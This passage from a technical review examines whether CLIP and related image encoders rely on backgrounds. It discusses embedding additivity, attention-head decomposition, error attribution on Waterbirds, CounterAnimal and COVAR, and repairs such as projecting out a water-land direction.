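An encoder that ignored backgrounds would match CLIP's score of 0.82 if its similarity were 0.34, and SigLIP 2's 0.91 if its similarity were 0.66. So the ranking of the encoders could reflect the width of their cones rather than how they combine objects with scenes. The results for the text encoders, for which the paper does report the similarity, support this possibility. Ignoring one of the two words would account for CLIP's whole score there, and for nearly all of the smaller SigLIP 2's. The smaller SigLIP 2's single-word prompts had an average similarity of 0.71, which would give a score of 0.92, and its measured score was 0.93.

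A high score also cannot show that the background outweighs the object, because the score is based on a sum that gives the two equal weight. With $c = 0$, an encoder that gave the background three times the weight of the object would score 0.89, and so would an encoder that gave the object three times the weight of the background.

Subtracting the average embedding first would correct for the cone. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, where they plotted CLIP's embeddings without the largest component to remove the effect of the mean. The embeddings of ImageNet photographs still formed streaks in particular directions, while those of white-noise images formed a shapeless cloud. A statistical test on a larger CLIP model showed the same difference. CLIP's embeddings therefore have structure beyond their shared direction, as the additive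 account requires, but the test does not show that any of this structure represents backgrounds.

### Additivity measured from the average

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) provides a better-controlled measurement, though for pairs of objects instead of an object and its background. Its main image set contains 7,392 realistic computer-generated scenes, each with two animals in various colours. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each coloured animal by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contained it. They then measured how much of the variation around the average embedding could be explained by adding the vectors for the two animals in each scene.

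For CLIP, the sum explained 75% of the variation, or 84% when each animal had a separate vector for each position in the scene. Random vectors gave 1%, so a shared direction does not inflate this measure. An untrained network reached 47% and 53%, which suggests that much of the additivity comes from how such networks process images rather than from what they learn.

DINOv2, which learns from images without any text, reached 78% and 86%. It was at least as additive as CLIP here, but came last in Zaazou and Thomas's test. The difference may be due to the methods, because an object with no scene around it is an unusual picture, and DINOv2's embedding of it may differ from what the same object adds to a full scene. Uselis and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their object vectors from full scenes. If their result also holds for backgrounds, additivity is not specific to training on images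 and text, and cannot explain why CLIP in particular would rely on backgrounds.

They also edited the embeddings of simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, subtracting one object's vector, adding another's, and looking for the real scene with the most similar embedding. With CLIP, this was almost always the intended scene when the two objects in the original picture differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape. They suggest this may be because the contributions of similar objects overlap, so removing one disturbs the other.

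Similarly, if most gulls in the training photographs are at sea, the vector for a gull may point partly towards the sea. Then, even if the embedding were a perfect sum of bird and background, subtracting all of the sea would also remove some of the gull.

Linear probes provide the best support for the first half of the view, that CLIP encodes the object. CLIP is poor at matching scenes with text that says which colour belongs to which object. But when Uselis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the image embeddings alone, it identified the objects, colour included, in 96% of the scenes (a similar comparison in the appendix gives 88%). The information was in the embedding, but the comparison with text did not use it. The probe was also right 71% of the time on an untrained encoder, so not all of its success reflects what CLIP has learned.

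Waterbirds poses an easier problem than matching colours to objects, since each picture has one bird in one scene. An embedding that only listed what is in the picture would include both "gull" and "forest" without marking the gull as the subject, so both could affect the comparison with a class prompt.

For birds, Zaazou and Thomas report a worst-group accuracy of 91.3% after retraining only CLIP's final classifier using group labels, compared with 51.3% zero-shot. That is hard to explain if the embedding does not distinguish the birds. The result is less conclusive if they fine-tuned the encoder first, as people often do with this method, because the encoder could have learned to distinguish the birds then.

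### Present does not mean decisive

Even a perfect additivity score would show only that the embedding encodes the background. The score uses no prompts, so it is the same whether the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds or gulls from pelicans. The background affects the answer only through its component along $d$, which is one direction in a space of several hundred dimensions.

The same paper's Waterbirds accuracies allow a rough check. If high additivity led to background errors, the most additive model should have the lowest worst-group accuracy.

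| Model | Additivity score | Zero-shot worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 0.91 | 50.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 51.3% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 0.79 | 47.2% |

SigLIP 2 and the first CLIP model perform almost equally well despite very different additivity scores, and the least additive model performs worst. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a class offset could hide one, but the table doesn't support the idea that additivity itself causes the errors.

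Zaazou and Thomas also drew a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The images grouped first by background and then by kind of bird. Such maps can distort distances, but this one suggests that changing the background moves an embedding further than changing the bird does. In both of Yang and colleagues' models, however, the bird affected the answer at least as much as the background did. These findings can both be true if much of the movement caused by the background is at right angles to $d$.

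The word "outweigh" is therefore best applied to single images, because the background can affect CLIP's output more than the bird does in a particular photograph, even if the bird has more effect on average.

In another experiment, they averaged the embeddings of images showing one object on many random backgrounds. As the number of backgrounds grew, the average became more similar to text naming the object and less similar to text naming any background. The additive view predicts this, because the images share the object but have different backgrounds. The paper also reports that the variance left over from the backgrounds fell in inverse proportion to the number of images. This is much weaker evidence, because the variance of an average of independent samples falls at that rate whatever is being averaged.

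### Where the background enters the embedding

The experiments so far treat the encoder as a sealed box. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked inside CLIP's Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them in a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. The final embedding is therefore a sum of what the layers added. Each attention layer is in turn a sum over several *attention heads*, units that gather information from different patches. Write $c_{l,h}$ for the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, after the encoder has mapped it into the space that images share with text. Then, up to a positive scale factor,

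$$u \cdot d = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} \cdot d + \text{the remaining terms}$$

This sum is almost exact, unlike the sum of bird and background, because it follows from how the encoder computes its output. If some heads responded only to scenery, adding up their terms would give the background term directly.

The researchers used open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B. To see which parts of the model mattered, they replaced each tested part's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images, so that it no longer varied between images. Doing this to every layer component other than attention lowered a ViT-L model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four made much difference.

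They then labelled the 64 heads in those four layers using a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each head, an algorithm picked the description along which the head's output varied most, removed that direction, and repeated. Some heads had a clear theme. In layer 22, head 2 matched places, such as "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", while head 6 matched animals, such as "Majestic soaring birds" and "An image with cats". Head 1 in the same layer matched shapes, and head 11 in layer 21 matched countries and regions.

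This is close to what the view requires, because scenery and animals enter the embedding through different heads. But many heads are less specialized. The top descriptions for head 4 in layer 22 include dogs, toddlers and a "Serene waterfront scene". Location also isn't quite the same as background, since one head that identifies places picked out Paris from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower, which many people would call the object of the photograph.

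The embedding can also be divided by patch. Gandelsman and colleagues used the patch contributions to outline objects in ImageNet photographs and classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. But by the last few layers, each patch has already exchanged information with the others, so the contribution from a patch of leaves could include information about the gull beside it.

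The decomposition covers only direct contributions, so it misses indirect effects for heads too. If an early layer detects a forest and this changes how a later "animal" head responds to the gull, the decomposition attributes the effect to the animal head. Deleting the location heads raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but deleting random heads can too, so the improvement alone does not prove that the heads' labels are right.

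Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to five other image encoders, including DINOv2 and several trained only on ImageNet. These have no text encoder, so the researchers learned linear maps from each component's output into CLIP's embedding space, where text could describe it. They scored how closely each component's output followed the whole embedding along a set of related descriptions, rather than giving the component one label. For location, the descriptions were "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh".

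Location was spread over many components. In DeiT, an ImageNet classifier, a large fraction of the components could pick out pictures of forests and beaches. Single components could also respond to several kinds of feature, and in the largest models hardly any component responded strongly to one feature by itself. Encoders trained without captions therefore also represent scenes, which agrees with Uselis and colleagues' finding that additivity does not depend on text. The maps into CLIP's space could still carry over some of CLIP's own associations, although the researchers constrained them to limit this.

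When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers one at a time, starting from the last, the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 fell to zero within a few layers. Models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers were gone. Since most of what directly shapes CLIP's embedding comes from a few late layers, its background information is probably easier to reach than an ImageNet classifier's, but no single head in those layers holds all of it.

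## How much of the error the background causes

Finding background information in an embedding does not show how many errors the background causes. Waterbirds measures this only partly, because its images are composites. Ordinary photographs are a more realistic test, but the cause of an error is harder to identify because the animal and its surroundings were photographed together.

### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

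Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal and removed poor ones by hand, including those where the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the picture. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, sky or human.

CLIP chose the final groups. A ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M picked a name for each photograph from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, the researchers kept the animal. The background with the highest accuracy became its easy group and the one with the lowest its hard group. The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. These are the selecting model's accuracies for six of them:

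| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Human hand | 17.02% |
| Ptarmigan | Snow | 96.49% | Grass | 67.29% |
| Prairie chicken | Grass | 59.85% | Snow | 17.24% |
| Water snake | Water | 68.87% | Ground | 1.23% |

The water snake has the largest fall of all 45 animals, and its name contains its easy background, as "waterbird" does.

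Ptarmigans are easier to recognize on snow than on grass, while the reverse is true of prairie chickens, which are similar-looking grouse. Zaazou and Thomas use the pair to test trained classifiers for this reason. The reversal shows that snow doesn't make every bird harder to recognize. But ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so a ptarmigan on grass usually looks different from one on snow. Arctic foxes change colour too. For these animals, comparing results on the two backgrounds also means comparing results for winter and summer colouring.

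*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, an earlier version of the work, calls the groups "common" and "counter", and later papers often use those names. The names are misleading because the researchers sorted the backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often they occur.

### ImageNet classifiers on the same photographs

Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. An ImageNet ViT-B/16's average accuracy over the 45 animals fell from 84.97% on the easy photographs to 74.98% on the hard ones, a loss of 9.99 points. The average for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of encoder fell from 73.08% to 56.56%, a loss of 16.52 points.

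This CLIP model gets 26.9% of the easy photographs wrong and 43.4% of the hard ones. Even if the background caused that whole 16.5-point difference, it would account for only 38% of the model's errors on the hard photographs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned correlations from web data that hardly affect ImageNet models. The counts from LAION-5B fit this conclusion, since the easy background was more common for most of the animals. On another reading, the comparison was unfair, because the researchers picked the pairs on which a CLIP model failed, and some of the hard photographs would be difficult on any background.

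Selection can produce a gap by itself. Suppose an animal has four backgrounds with 130 photographs each, and CLIP's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. The best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 9 points on average by chance, well over the 5-point threshold. If the gap arises because one group contains more blurred or awkwardly posed animals, other models will also do worse on those photographs.

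The selecting model lost 30.18 points on the finished dataset, while OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost 23.51. Losses for individual animals vary more between models. For the vulture, the selecting model lost 46 points, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION-400M data lost 9. With OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, the selecting model's average loss drops to 23.46 points, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the prompt. OpenAI's nine CLIP models, which had no part in the selection, still lose between 13 and 24 points with the simpler prompt, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

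The ImageNet ViT-B/16 is also the better classifier on easy photographs, and better classifiers tend to lose less accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared effective robustness to account for this and still found the ImageNet models more robust, but the difference is small. OpenAI's nine CLIP models fall an average of 1.4 points below a straight line fitted to the accuracies of the study's 15 ImageNet models, with individual models ranging from 4.4 points below the line to 2.4 above it.

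Wang and colleagues then repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 instead of CLIP. For both versions of the dataset, the next table pairs OpenAI's models with ImageNet classifiers that have similar accuracy on the easy images.

| Model that chose the pairs | CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet classifier | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
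| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 56.6% | ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 67.6% | ResNet-101 | 82.4% | 59.5% |

CLIP did about as well as the matched ImageNet model, or somewhat worse, on pairs chosen using CLIP. It was 7 to 8 points ahead on pairs chosen using an ImageNet model. Because the ranking depends on which model is used to choose the pairs, CounterAnimal does not show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet classifiers do.

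In the repeat, both ViT-B/16 models lost accuracy even on pairs chosen using the other kind of model. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost 18.42 points on the pairs chosen using the ResNet-50 and 9.99 on those chosen using CLIP. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 lost about 17 points on both sets. The best ImageNet classifiers, however, lost only about 8 points on CLIP's pairs.

That shared loss could come from photographs that are inherently hard to classify, or from correlations that both kinds of training data contain. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, and its polar bears are probably on snow or ice more often than on grass. Wang and colleagues list nine animals for which they compared the two selections, and the easy background was the same for eight of them.

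### Taking the background away

If the background causes the gap, removing the background should close it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on CounterAnimal. They used the segmentation model HQES to outline the objects in each photograph, put each object on plain grey, and cropped and enlarged it. CLIP then classified the resulting images.

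For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. On this evidence, the background causes up to 43% of the gap, and the rest comes from the animals themselves or how people photographed them. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background is a factor but may not be the main reason the hard photographs are harder.

In the main experiment, the animal was taken to be the outlined object to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct name. This method uses the answer, so it could inflate accuracy. It makes little difference to the gap, however, because the gap was still 8.8 points when the object was instead the one a set of five CLIP models was most certain about, which doesn't require the answer.

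Cropping is a bigger problem because it also enlarges the animals. If animals in the hard photographs tend to be further away, enlarging them removes that disadvantage too, and part of the 43% is not due to the background. Poor outlines make the background's share look smaller than it is. The gap was still 12.7 points with outlines from a weaker method, FT-Dinosaur, so some of the 8.5 points that remain with HQES may come from leftover background or missing parts of the animal.

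Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the object as an extra input but still sees the whole picture. Its accuracy was higher than CLIP's, at 84.4% instead of 79.0% on easy photographs and 69.2% instead of 62.0% on hard ones. The gap between easy and hard photographs narrowed by only 1.8 points, possibly because accuracies have less room to differ near 100%. On the normal scale used for Waterbirds, the gap was 0.50 with CLIP and 0.51 with AlphaCLIP. AlphaCLIP may still use what lies outside the outline, so this test is weaker evidence than the one with grey backgrounds.

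A background can also prevent errors. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) shows a car that CLIP recognizes in the full photograph but labels a plug in a tight crop. It also shows an apple that CLIP recognizes in the crop but labels a tennis ball in the full photograph. Removing both backgrounds would correct one error and cause another, leaving accuracy unchanged. Counting the errors that backgrounds cause therefore requires comparing CLIP's labels for each photograph with and without its background.

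### The case that most errors are mix-ups between look-alikes

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, did look at individual photographs, and they attribute far fewer errors to the background. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, measures which parts of a picture account for its similarity to a class name. It works on CLIP models with a Vision Transformer, mainly OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

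1. CLIP divides the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each one.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, groups patches with similar embeddings. One cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
3. The researchers block attention to one cluster at every layer, so that CLIP computes the image embedding without it.
4. They measure how far the similarity to the class name falls, and repeat this for each cluster.

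If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Colouring each patch by the importance of its cluster gives a heatmap. To check whether these heatmaps show the parts of an image that CLIP uses, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than when they ranked the pixels with any of the earlier methods they tried.

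For each misclassified photograph, they then made a heatmap for the name CLIP had chosen. They used GroundedSAM, a segmentation tool, to mark the foreground and background, and counted the error as background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether the chosen animal and the true one look alike.

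CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% of those in the hard group to the background. They do not state that these are percentages of the errors rather than of all photographs, but they must be, because the same breakdown lists 60.4% for confusion between look-alikes, which is higher than CLIP's error rate in either group.

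Background-driven errors occur on 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. This difference would explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two groups' error rates, or about a tenth. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, CounterAnimal mostly measures how hard it is to tell similar animals apart.

Most of CLIP's extra errors on hard backgrounds are apparently choices between close candidates. When Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true name was among CLIP's top five, the accuracy drop on hard backgrounds shrank from 16.52 to 6.53 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. When they gave CLIP only the 20 most confusable names for each animal, the drop was still 17.15 points.

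### What the heatmap can miss

A close choice is exactly where a background can make the difference. Suppose CLIP sees a ptarmigan on grass, and each part of the photograph adds the following invented amounts to its similarity with two names:

| Part of the photograph | "Ptarmigan" | "Prairie chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Grass | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.084 | 0.088 |

CLIP answers "prairie chicken", but would have given the right answer without the grass. The error still counts as foreground-driven, because the bird has 89% of the importance in the heatmap for that name. GPT-4o would presumably agree that the two birds look alike, and the error would be classified as a confusion between similar species.

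The heatmap explains why the picture resembles a prairie chicken at all, which is mostly because it contains a grouse. The error depends on why the picture resembles a prairie chicken *more than* a ptarmigan. To find that out, one would measure how much blocking a cluster changes the difference between the two similarities:

$$(s^{\text{chosen}} - s^{\text{true}}) - (s_k^{\text{chosen}} - s_k^{\text{true}})$$

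In the example, this is −0.002 for the bird and +0.006 for the grass, so the grass causes the error. Agarwal and colleagues could have run this test, since their method can block the background and recompute the similarity to any name. A simpler version would count the errors that blocking the background corrects.

In one example, CLIP labelled a jaguar a cheetah while the heatmap lay on the animal. The two cats are easy to confuse, but cheetahs also often appear in photographs of open grassland. The heatmap doesn't rule out that the background led CLIP to choose cheetah over jaguar.

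The foreground masks could lower the background's measured share of the error further. The researchers prompted GroundedSAM with the animal's name followed by "foreground objects", so that a distracting object such as a bucket would count as foreground. But some of CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds are themselves objects, such as trees, rocks and human hands. If CLIP misclassified a dung beetle because of the hand holding it, the error might well count as foreground-driven.

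The 6.23% and 7.26% are therefore best read as the errors in which the background dominates CLIP's match with the wrong name. They leave out errors in which the background contributes less but still changes a close decision, and nobody has counted those yet.

### New backgrounds from an image generator

Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, that changes the background on purpose. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects, and had an image-editing model called Emu2 put each one on 20 new backgrounds, from a beach to a living room. That gave 33,000 pictures. (The full dataset has 396,000, because it also varies the size, angle and position of the objects.)

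OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. It lost over 50 points on alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, but little or nothing on chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. Taken at face value, this effect is much larger than the one the same researchers found in CounterAnimal.

The heatmaps explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy. The model got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, and 15.6% of those errors counted as background-driven, or 7.5% of all the edited pictures. It got about 24% of the originals wrong. If 9.1% of those errors were background-driven, the rate Agarwal and colleagues report for ImageNet as a whole, they made up about 2.2% of the originals. On that assumption, background-driven errors rose by about 5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by nearly 24.

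That leaves about 18 points to explain, even though only the background was supposed to change. In some of these errors, the background may have decided a close choice, and the heatmap would attribute that to the animal. The others may come from the image generator, Emu2. The researchers told it to edit only the background but did not measure whether it kept the subject intact. An editing model can also redraw the subject, and a slight change to the pattern of scales could make an alligator lizard look like another lizard.

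The pattern across classes fits both explanations. The water ouzel lives along streams, so CLIP may depend on the water to recognize it, but it is also a small, plain bird that would be easy to distort in editing. A chimpanzee is recognizable almost anywhere and would still be recognizable if redrawn somewhat inaccurately. Asking Emu2 to give each animal a new background of its *usual* kind would help to separate the two explanations, because any loss of accuracy on those pictures would come mostly from the editing.

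Agarwal and colleagues also list the names CLIP gave most often on each background. On railway tracks they were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The last two are not among COVAR's classes, so those answers were wrong, and the tracks are the obvious reason. Other entries are weaker evidence. The top answer for deserts was "Arabian camel", but COVAR contains 50 pictures of camels in the desert, so some of those answers may have been correct.

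### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Pasting avoids the redrawing problem because the bird keeps its original pixels. In Waterbirds, the experimenters also chose which birds went on which background, so the birds on land and on water should be about equally hard to recognize. If so, the drop in accuracy between the two backgrounds is mostly caused by the background. The drop was 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds in the OpenAI model that Ranasinghe and colleagues tested, and much larger in Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50.

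Some of the labels are wrong, though, as the group sizes show. The three splits contain 2,663 pictures labelled as waterbirds. CUB has at most 60 photographs of any species, so the 43 species on Ranasinghe and colleagues' list of waterbirds could supply at most 2,580. At least 83 of the pictures labelled as waterbirds must therefore show other species.

Some landbirds in CUB were labelled as waterbirds, probably because a text search for "tern" also matched "Eastern Towhee", "Western Meadowlark" and "Western Wood Pewee". These three species would account for up to 180 pictures, or 6.8% of the birds labelled as waterbirds.

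Label errors at that rate change CLIP's low scores only a little. Suppose 6.8% of the waterbirds in each test group are mislabeled landbirds, and Yang and colleagues' ViT classifies them as it does other landbirds on the same background. Correcting the labels would raise its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 34.0% to about 36.4%, and on waterbirds on water from 55.6% to about 59%. Its class offset would fall from 1.00 to 0.97, and its background effect would stay at 0.43.

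The label errors matter more for high scores. A zero-shot classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the two waterbird groups, so small differences between methods above 90% may mean very little. A network trained on Waterbirds can score higher, because the training split has the same wrong labels and the network can learn to classify towhees as waterbirds. A limited search found no comparison of CLIP's group accuracies on the original and corrected labels.

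The scenes may have a similar problem, because photographs of oceans and lakes often include birds. If a sparrow is pasted onto a sea with gulls in it, "waterbird" is a reasonable answer. Such images would lower the accuracy for landbirds on water and make the background effect look larger than it is. They would also fit the small residual in both of Yang and colleagues' models, where water seemed to affect landbirds more than land affected waterbirds. Running a bird detector on the scenes before anything is pasted in would show how many already contain birds.

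### An experiment that would separate the causes

CounterAnimal uses natural photographs but does not control which animal appears on which background. Waterbirds controls this but has only two artificial classes. An experiment could combine the two approaches by cutting the animals out of CounterAnimal's photographs and swapping their backgrounds, so that animals from both easy and hard photographs appear on each kind of background.

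Write $a_{Eh}$ for the accuracy on animals from easy photographs placed on hard backgrounds, and name the other three combinations the same way. The gap between easy and hard photographs then splits exactly into two parts:

$$a_{Ee} - a_{Hh} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{Ee} - a_{Eh}) + (a_{He} - a_{Hh})\big]}_{\text{background}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{Ee} - a_{He}) + (a_{Eh} - a_{Hh})\big]}_{\text{animal}}$$

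A brown arctic fox would stay brown when pasted onto snow, so any effect of the seasonal change in coat colour would be attributed to the animal, not the background. Each animal should keep its size and position in the frame. The researchers should paste it into a different photograph even when the kind of background stays the same, so that all four combinations contain the same traces of pasting. They should choose backgrounds by how often each appears with the animal in a random sample of web images, since choosing by CLIP's accuracy would bring back the selection problem. They should also test ImageNet classifiers on the same pictures.

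OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has a gap of about 16.5 points. If Wang and colleagues' account is right, most of that gap will be in the background part. Based on Agarwal and colleagues' percentages, the background part would be less than 2 points. It would be about 7 points if the share that Rubinstein and colleagues removed from the larger ViT-L/14 also applies here. The same pictures would also settle the argument about look-alikes, because one could count how often the model labels a ptarmigan as a prairie chicken when only the snow behind it changes to grass.

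## Whether removing the background signal restores worst-group accuracy

Testing a repair can help show what caused the errors. If worst-group accuracy recovers when researchers freeze CLIP's image encoder and change only what happens to its output, the embedding must already have contained the information needed to classify the birds, because later steps can't add information about the image. If accuracy recovers only after they retrain the encoder, the original encoder may have missed that information for some of the birds.

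Restoring worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that the background caused the errors. Yang and colleagues' ViT did worst on waterbirds on land mainly because of its class offset, which a repair aimed at the background could happen to correct.

### What a different threshold can achieve

CLIP answers "waterbird" when $u \cdot d$ is above zero, where $d$ is again the difference between the two prompt embeddings. The simplest repair is to move that threshold. If we again assume that the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, we can estimate how much this could help from the four group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published.

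| Change | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14@336px, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| One better threshold for all images | 52% | 67% |
| Separate thresholds for land and water scenes | 73% | 76% |

Using a single threshold for all pictures would nearly double the ViT's worst-group accuracy without reducing the background effect. A method that raises this ViT's accuracy from 34% to 67% may therefore have done nothing about backgrounds. The ResNet-50 is a cleaner test because it has almost no offset. Separate thresholds for pictures with and without land would cancel both the offset and the background effect, but using them requires knowing which pictures show land.

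In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the single-threshold repair. They subtracted the average embedding from the images and from the texts, which requires no information about water, land or birds. Subtracting one vector from both prompts leaves $d$ unchanged, so apart from any rescaling, this only moves the threshold. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 53.7% for CLIP ViT-L/14, from 35.4% to 45.8% for the ResNet-50 and from 41.4% to 47.2% for the smaller ViT-B/32.

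Whitening the embeddings, which gives them the same variance in every direction, raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 16 points, to 51.5%, but lowered its average accuracy from 80.6% to 53.1%. Both results are close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Worst-group accuracy started below 50%, so it would rise even if whitening had left the model unable to tell the classes apart.

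### Deleting background parts of the image embedding

If some components of the embedding encode the background, removing them should improve worst-group accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed ten components that responded to location, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose. Removing random attention heads can also raise it, perhaps because every component also adds a constant to the score, so removing one shifts the decision threshold.

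In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rewrite an image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings, so that background words such as "forest" or "bamboo" can be removed. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%. This is a shift of 0.3 standard deviations on the probit scale, small enough to come from either removing the background or a general shift towards "waterbird". Accuracy on landbirds would help to tell these apart, since a general shift would lower it on both backgrounds. If the classifier was a probe trained on Waterbirds, the 48% reflects that dataset's skew as well as what CLIP learned in pretraining.

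The sum of words also leaves out part of the original embedding, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Their own method finds concepts in the image embeddings themselves:

1. It factorizes a table of embeddings into its main directions of variation.
2. It rotates those directions so that each image scores highly on only a few of them (a standard technique called Varimax).
3. It labels each direction with the text descriptions that lie furthest along it.

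The resulting directions are at right angles to each other, so removing one leaves an image's scores on the others unchanged. But a single direction can still mix concepts; a "sea" direction, for example, could also partly represent gulls.

Zhao and colleagues report that removing the background concepts increased worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. From a starting accuracy of 50%, that would be a rise to about 61% if the increase is relative, or about 73% if it is in percentage points.

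*Label-free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a few active features from a much larger set. DIAL uses prompts such as "water background" to find the features to remove. When Zaazou and Thomas ran DIAL on their ViT-B/16 CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.7%.

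### Removing the water-land direction by hand

Several repairs remove a single direction from the embedding. In an invented space with three axes, let the first separate waterbirds (positive) from landbirds (negative), the second separate water scenes (positive) from land scenes (negative), and the third hold everything else. A gull in a forest and the two prompts might be

$$u = (0.30,\ -0.40,\ 0.87), \quad v_{\text{water}} = (0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.93), \quad v_{\text{land}} = (-0.20,\ -0.30,\ 0.93)$$

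The similarities are

$$u \cdot v_{\text{water}} = 0.06 - 0.12 + 0.81 = 0.75, \qquad u \cdot v_{\text{land}} = -0.06 + 0.12 + 0.81 = 0.87$$

so CLIP answers "landbird". Now take $b = (0, 1, 0)$ as the water-land direction. To remove it, measure how far $u$ extends along $b$ and subtract that much of $b$:

$$u' = u - (u \cdot b)\,b = (0.30,\ -0.40,\ 0.87) + 0.40 \times (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.30,\ 0,\ 0.87)$$

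The similarities become 0.06 + 0.81 = 0.87 for "waterbird" and −0.06 + 0.81 = 0.75 for "landbird", so the model correctly picks "waterbird". Scaling $u'$ back to length 1 would multiply both similarities by the same factor, so the answer would not change.

Removing $b$ from the prompts instead has the same effect on the difference between the two similarities, because

$$\big(u - (u \cdot b)\,b\big) \cdot d = u \cdot \big(d - (d \cdot b)\,b\big)$$

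In practice, nobody knows the exact water-land direction, so researchers usually estimate it from text, for example by subtracting the embedding of "a photo with a land background" from that of "a photo with a water background". If web captions often mention water and gulls together, the estimate will tilt towards waterbirds. The next table gives the score $u \cdot d$ for four pictures, with a slight tilt of $b = (0.28, 0.96, 0)$ and a strong tilt of $b = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A positive score means "waterbird".

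| Picture | Nothing removed | Exact direction removed | Slight tilt | Strong tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull at sea | +0.36 | +0.12 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gull in a forest | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Sparrow in a forest | −0.36 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sparrow at sea | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.02 |

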